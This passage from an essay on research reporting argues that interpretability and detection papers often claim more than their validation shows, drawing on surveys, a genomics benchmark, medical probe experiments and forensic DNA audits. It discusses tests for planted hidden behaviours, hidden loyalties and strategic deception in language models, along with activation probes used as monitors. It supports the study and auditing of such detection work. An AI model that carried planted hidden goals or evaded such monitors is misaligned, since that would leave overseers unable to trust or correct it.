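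Without labels, researchers can sometimes show that a test's sensitivity or specificity has changed, but they can't confirm that both have stayed the same. If the invented test's sensitivity and specificity were still 0.80 and 0.933, it would flag between 6.7 and 80 percent of any large population. A flag rate of 2 percent would show that at least one of the two had changed. A rate of 10 percent would be compatible with those values, but also with many others. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has confidently labelled examples of strategic deception. Without such examples, researchers currently have no direct way to test whether planted cases resemble real ones.

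### Wording that matches the evidence

A sentence can also be calibrated, meaning that its strength matches the evidence for it. This kind of calibration requires no minimum number of known cases, because an author who has none can say so. But the number and kind of known cases limit what the author can claim.

Gao distinguishes three levels of claim for tests that read activations. The lowest is that the activations contain information about the target, which requires a probe that ranks new cases well. The next is that the probe improves on a good predictor that uses only the text. The highest is that the probe works as an alarm, which also requires a threshold fixed in advance, a measured false-alarm rate, enough positive cases and evidence that the threshold transfers. Of the four experiments, two supported the middle claim and two supported only the lowest. None supported the highest,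 although one probe combined with text features had an AUROC of 0.957.

Authors can apply the same care to the word "calibrated". *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) evaluates a malware detector on eight validation cases. The detector's adjusted probabilities had a Brier score worse than 0.25, which is what a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. The paper reports this as a sign of failure but adds that eight cases can't establish whether the probabilities are calibrated.

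The invented team could state its assumption in the same sentence as its guarantee:

> If new clean models are exchangeable with our 30 controls, a threshold at the highest control score has at most a 3.2 percent chance of flagging a given new clean model, averaged over possible sets of controls. We have not measured how many naturally arising cases this threshold would miss.

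## How papers claim more than their validation shows

In 2026, three research groups each published a survey of how interpretability papers support their claims. Two of the surveys covered papers on language models, and the third covered papers on models of DNA.

### Causal language that goes beyond the method

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They used a scale with three rungs, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests. On the bottom rung, a researcher observes that a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, which supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. On the middle rung, the researcher changes the activations and the model refuses more often, which supports the claim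 that changing those activations changes refusal on the prompts tested. Claims on the top rung are about what would have happened in a particular case, for example that a different activation would have made the model refuse a prompt it actually answered. They also put claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique on this rung.

Of the survey's 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 44 to 63 percent) used language stronger than the method supports. Most of the gaps were one rung, typically because researchers had changed activations and then written about "the circuit", which implies that there is only one. If researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" refusal, the survey counts a gap of two rungs, because its coding scheme treats "encodes" as top-rung language.

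The coders were language models. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications with some human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims from fixed instructions. Their agreement on how strong the wording was came to 0.56 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), below the target of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The models counted between 34 and 66 percent of the claims as too strong, and Opus 4.5 itself counted 42 percent with the fixed instructions. The interval of 44 to 63 percent accounts only for the choice of papers, so the full uncertainty is wider.

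Researchers who write "the circuit" may be following a naming convention and mean only the circuit they found. Joshi and colleagues accept that the scale in their survey can't distinguish this use from a stronger claim. When they stopped counting the 12 claims whose gap depended only on conventional wording, the share fell to 47 percent. Even this count may treat the word "encodes" too strictly. Their checklist for authors pairs "X encodes Y" with bottom-rung evidence, so a paper about a probe could pass the checklist and still count as overstated in the survey.

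The coding also ignored hedges, counting "may encode" the same as "encodes", because Joshi and colleagues wanted to measure what a hurried reader or a policymaker might take from a paper. They warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Several groups have replicated the results of one paper whose wording was coded as too strong.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined 10 papers and found that none had a section listing its identification assumptions, although 6 discussed them in part. An identification assumption is something that has to be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, suppose a researcher replaces the activations of one attention head and the model's answer changes. To conclude that the model normally uses this head, the researcher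 has to assume that the replacement didn't switch on another pathway that is usually inactive.

Lin and Liu also found no section on assumptions in a further 30 papers, but this adds very little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has one. The two coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it offered a validation score instead. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers offered a score instead, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They chose the first 10 papers deliberately, used only one coder for them, and say that the sample can't show how common the problem is.

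Later findings can undermine a paper's unstated assumptions. Lin and Liu cite a study in which about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This was a problem for earlier papers that had tacitly assumed a model has one true set of features for an autoencoder to find.

### Selected successes in genomics

The largest survey, *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026), covers the neighbouring field of genomics. The researchers used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods. One of them checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with the model 98 percent of the time. The survey found that 86 percent of the papers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on looking at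 the output and judging whether it made sense, and most reported only one to three successes. The papers usually didn't disclose whether other cases had been examined, so the survey can't show how many failures were left out.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how often such methods succeed. They trained three models to predict where five proteins bind to DNA, and used five methods to rate how much each position in a DNA sequence mattered to the prediction. More than 88,000 sequences had a binding site known from other research. For each of these, they scored the overlap between the known site and the stretch of DNA that the method rated most important, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

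On one of the models, the median overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, but between about 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX, which the researchers had also expected to be easy. For SP1 and TBP, whose sites resemble the DNA around them, most sequences had an overlap close to zero with every method.

Overlap can be low even when the method works, because the model may have learned to rely on the surrounding DNA instead of the binding site. The researchers therefore also masked the positions that each method rated highest. For SP1 and TBP, the predictions hardly changed, so the methods probably hadn't found what the model was using either. But if the model was using the overall composition of the sequence, no short list of positions could have captured it.

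None of the three surveys measures how often papers overstate detection power. Joshi and colleagues coded causal language, as did Lin and Liu. Zhou and colleagues counted methods, successes and kinds of validation. Suppose a paper reports that a probe "predicts deception with 95 percent sensitivity" but gives no false-alarm rate. The claim and the method are both on the bottom rung of the three-rung scale, so the scale shows no gap between them.

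### Counts that don't support a rate

Selected examples can make a weak test look strong. Suppose the invented team tries a new tool on 30 planted models, and the tool has a 20 percent chance of naming each hidden behaviour. The team then has a 96 percent chance of at least three successes, enough for three convincing case studies. Zhou and colleagues show one sequence where the important positions fall exactly on the binding site and another where they miss it completely, and report that for most of the proteins the misses were far more common. If the invented team got six successes, it could write:

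> The tool named the behaviour in 6 of 30 models. We describe three of the six, which we chose because their outputs are easy to follow.

A high hit rate can also mislead when it is reported without a false-alarm rate. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from forensic science, where laboratories use software to assess whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample from a crime scene. One laboratory artificially degraded a DNA sample and checked how the software scored the person it came from, but didn't check the scores for people whose DNA wasn't in the sample. That experiment can't show whether the software would also implicate the wrong person. The laboratory could accurately write, "We tested degraded DNA only against its true source, so we don't know how degradation affects false matches."

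Repeated runs can also make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a team runs its test five times on each of 20 planted models and gets 80 flags in 100 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a Wilson interval of 71 to 87 percent. But if all five runs on a model always agree, the result is equivalent to 16 hits out of 20, and the interval is 58 to 92 percent. The team should report "80 of 100 runs, five on each of 20 models" and calculate the interval using models, not runs, as the independent units.

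In their survey, Joshi and colleagues rightly calculated their interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single claims. Each paper contributed an average of 3.7 claims, and an author who writes "encodes" once will probably write it again. Treating the 185 claims as independent would have narrowed the interval from 44–63 percent to roughly 46–61 percent.

### Claims about structures and cases nobody checked

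Joshi and colleagues explain why a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs a model's activations well may not have discovered the model's concepts, although a researcher may report that it has. Suppose an autoencoder has one entry for speech and one for music. A second autoencoder could instead have one entry for their sum and one for their difference, with a decoder that undoes the mixing. Its reconstructions would be identical. Training also rewards sparsity, which rules out many such mixtures, but several different sets of features can still score about equally well. In the synthetic tests described earlier, autoencoders that explained 71 percent of the variance recovered as few as 7 percent of the true features. A researcher with the same score on a real model could write: "The autoencoder explains 71 percent of the variance in the activations. We do not know what share of the model's features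 it recovers."

Researchers can also generalise too far from one kind of known case. In the genomics benchmark, CTCF and MAX account for 84 percent of the sequences with a known binding site, while SP1 and TBP account for less than 5 percent. Every method failed on SP1 and TBP, but an average over all the sequences would barely reflect this. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting each protein separately. A paper on planted behaviours would make the same mistake if it claimed that a test "detects hidden loyalties" after trying it only on models fine-tuned on example conversations. An accurate report would name the kind of case: "The test flagged 16 of 20 models that we had fine-tuned on conversations showing a loyalty to one country. We did not try loyalties planted in any other way."

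Finding nothing is weak evidence of absence unless the test would probably have found the thing if it were there. If a researcher removes an attention head that seems to track the subject of a sentence and the model's answers stay the same, the model may still track the subject. Lin and Liu point out that removing one part may have no effect because the network spreads the information over many parts. The researcher could write: "Removing this head did not change the answers. Other heads may carry the same information, and we did not remove them together." The same caution applies to a developer's report that an audit found no hidden goals.

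### Detecting an error and fixing it

A test that detects an error in a model's activations doesn't necessarily provide a way to correct it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this with 400 medical cases, of which doctors had classified 144 as hazards and 256 as benign. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model from Alibaba, recognised 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent) in its written replies, yet a linear probe on its activations separated the hazards from the benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

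The researchers then tried to correct the 79 misses by changing the activations. Their most successful method took the difference between the average activations for recognised and missed hazards, and added it while the model was writing. At the greatest strength they tried, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses (24 percent) and undid 4 of the 65 earlier detections, so the model would recognise 80 of the 144 hazards (56 percent). At a tenth of that strength, the method corrected 5 misses and undid 5 detections, while a random vector corrected 7 and undid 7.

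Even the 24 percent may be optimistic, because the researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they used to calculate it. The counts also leave out the benign cases, where a vector that makes the model raise the alarm more often could increase false alarms.

Basu and colleagues provide good evidence that detecting an error is different from fixing it, but they exaggerate the difference. They subtract a sensitivity of 45.1 percent from an AUROC of 98.2 percent and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal information and its replies. These numbers measure different things, so a fair comparison would instead use the probe's sensitivity at 84 percent specificity, which is the specificity of the model's own replies.

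The 45 percent sensitivity is probably too low as well. The program that classified the replies looked for keywords and missed advice worded in the third person, such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. An improved version measured the model's sensitivity at 73 percent. About 40 of the 79 misses may therefore have been adequate replies, and some of the 19 corrections may have changed only the wording.

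The probe may also have been detecting the source of the text, which is easier than recognising hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were messages from real patients. A probe that detected only the source would have an AUROC of 0.83. Reporting the AUROC separately for the two sources would show how much the result depends on this difference.

Basu and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the 20 most strongly associated ones to their average level in recognised hazards. This corrected no misses and spoiled no detections. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The change may also have been too small, since about 1,455 features were active for each token. Setting random features had no effect either, so the experiment doesn't show that this procedure could have changed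 the replies even with the right features.

The paper's full title states that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors", which is stronger than its results, so a negative claim can go too far as well. A sentence that matches the evidence would be:

A probe separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, although the two groups came mostly from different sources. Our best method for changing activations corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of 65 detections into misses.

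Detection can be useful without correction. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. That use would still require a threshold and a false-alarm rate, which an AUROC doesn't provide.

### What medicine has tried

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes results look better than they are. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* defines it by its effect on readers, so authors can spin results without intending to mislead anyone. *Overinterpretation and misreporting of diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013) examined 126 papers on medical tests from journals with high impact factors and found that 39 (31 percent) overinterpreted their results. In 29 papers the abstract was too optimistic, and in 8 the conclusions came from selected subgroups. Omissions that make spin easier were far more common: 89 percent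 of the papers lacked a sample size calculation, and 57 percent lacked confidence intervals for accuracy.

The medical survey's 31 percent isn't comparable with the 53.5 percent for interpretability, because the medical survey compared conclusions with results, while Joshi and colleagues compared verbs with methods. A survey comparing the conclusions of interpretability papers with their results would be more useful for judging claims about detection.

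The main response in medicine is the STARD reporting checklist. *Has the quality of reporting improved* assessed 66 studies published before and after authors had to use it. Reporting improved significantly, but the median study still reported only 18.5 of 29 items. The items still poorly reported included thresholds chosen in advance, missing and unclear results, sample size calculations and two-by-two tables. Readers need all of these to judge a detection rate.

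It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the checklist. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* compared studies of three kinds of heart scan from before and after the STARD checklist first appeared. Adherence rose from 65 to 74 percent for MRI and from 62 to 79 percent for CT, but stayed at about 72 percent for SPECT. Adherence was more closely related to a journal's impact factor than to whether the journal mentioned STARD in its instructions. Reporting may have been improving anyway, so a before-and-after comparison could overstate the checklist's effect. Requiring a checklist probably helps, but these studies don't show that it solves the problem.

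A complete report can still describe a biased study, so medical reviewers use a separate tool, QUADAS, to judge the risk of bias. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network*, a meta-analysis, used the second version, QUADAS-2, to assess its included studies. QUADAS-2 covers how researchers selected the patients, how they carried out and interpreted the test, how good the reference standard was, and whether every patient received it and was included in the analysis.

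The invented team could report every item on the STARD checklist and still do badly on QUADAS-2. Two things would count against it: it selected planted models and clean controls separately, and nobody has verified that the controls are clean. If the team also adjusted its hit rule after seeing the results, its interpretation of the test would count against it too.

Medicine now has AI versions of both tools. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes QUADAS-AI, which assesses bias in studies of AI-based diagnosis, and researchers published the matching checklist, STARD-AI, in 2025. Both were designed for AI systems that diagnose patients, so they would need adapting for tests that examine a network's activations.

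### Errors that auditors called expected

The forensic audits show how researchers can follow a standard and still overclaim. A US laboratory must run its own tests of DNA software before using it in criminal cases. ASB 018, a national standard for these tests, is meant to establish which kinds of DNA sample the software can handle. Judges have excluded results when a sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated.

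Jin and colleagues examined five reports from four laboratories on the program STRmix. When the software linked a sample to people who hadn't contributed to it, one report described this as "not a failure of STRmix". Another called the software's errors "not unexpected". A third reported false-positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false-negative rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that the software performed "as expected". None of the five reports called any error unacceptable or used the errors to decide which kinds of sample the software shouldn't analyse.

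Some errors are predictable. Software will confuse two relatives more often than two strangers, for example, because relatives have similar DNA. But a laboratory that never states in advance what error rate it would accept can call any result expected. A laboratory that had set a limit of 1 percent could write, "The false-positive rate reached 1.3 percent, above our limit of 1 percent, so we will not use the software on samples of this kind."

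All five reports could nevertheless pass as compliant with ASB 018, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, sensitivity and specificity but not to say what would count as failure. Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could to find out what it allows, and a stricter assessor might have rejected some of the reports. Only one of the five claimed to comply, and three predate the standard. The sample is also small, given that 91 US laboratories use STRmix.

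### Room for exploratory work

Some interpretability researchers worry that standards borrowed from medicine would hinder exploration. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, agree that it was good for a new field to start out "free-form and flexible", but think it now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They want minimal guidelines that researchers can revise, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The forensic audits suggest that this worry is justified. Lin and Liu likewise acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate.

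Joshi and colleagues write that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work, and a narrower claim doesn't require a larger experiment. A researcher who has found one striking case can report that the tool worked in that case, without a control group or a sample size calculation. They only need to add one sentence stating how many other cases they tried. Even a specialist can't work out from three successes how many attempts there were, so the argument that specialists may understand "the circuit" as shorthand doesn't justify leaving this number out.
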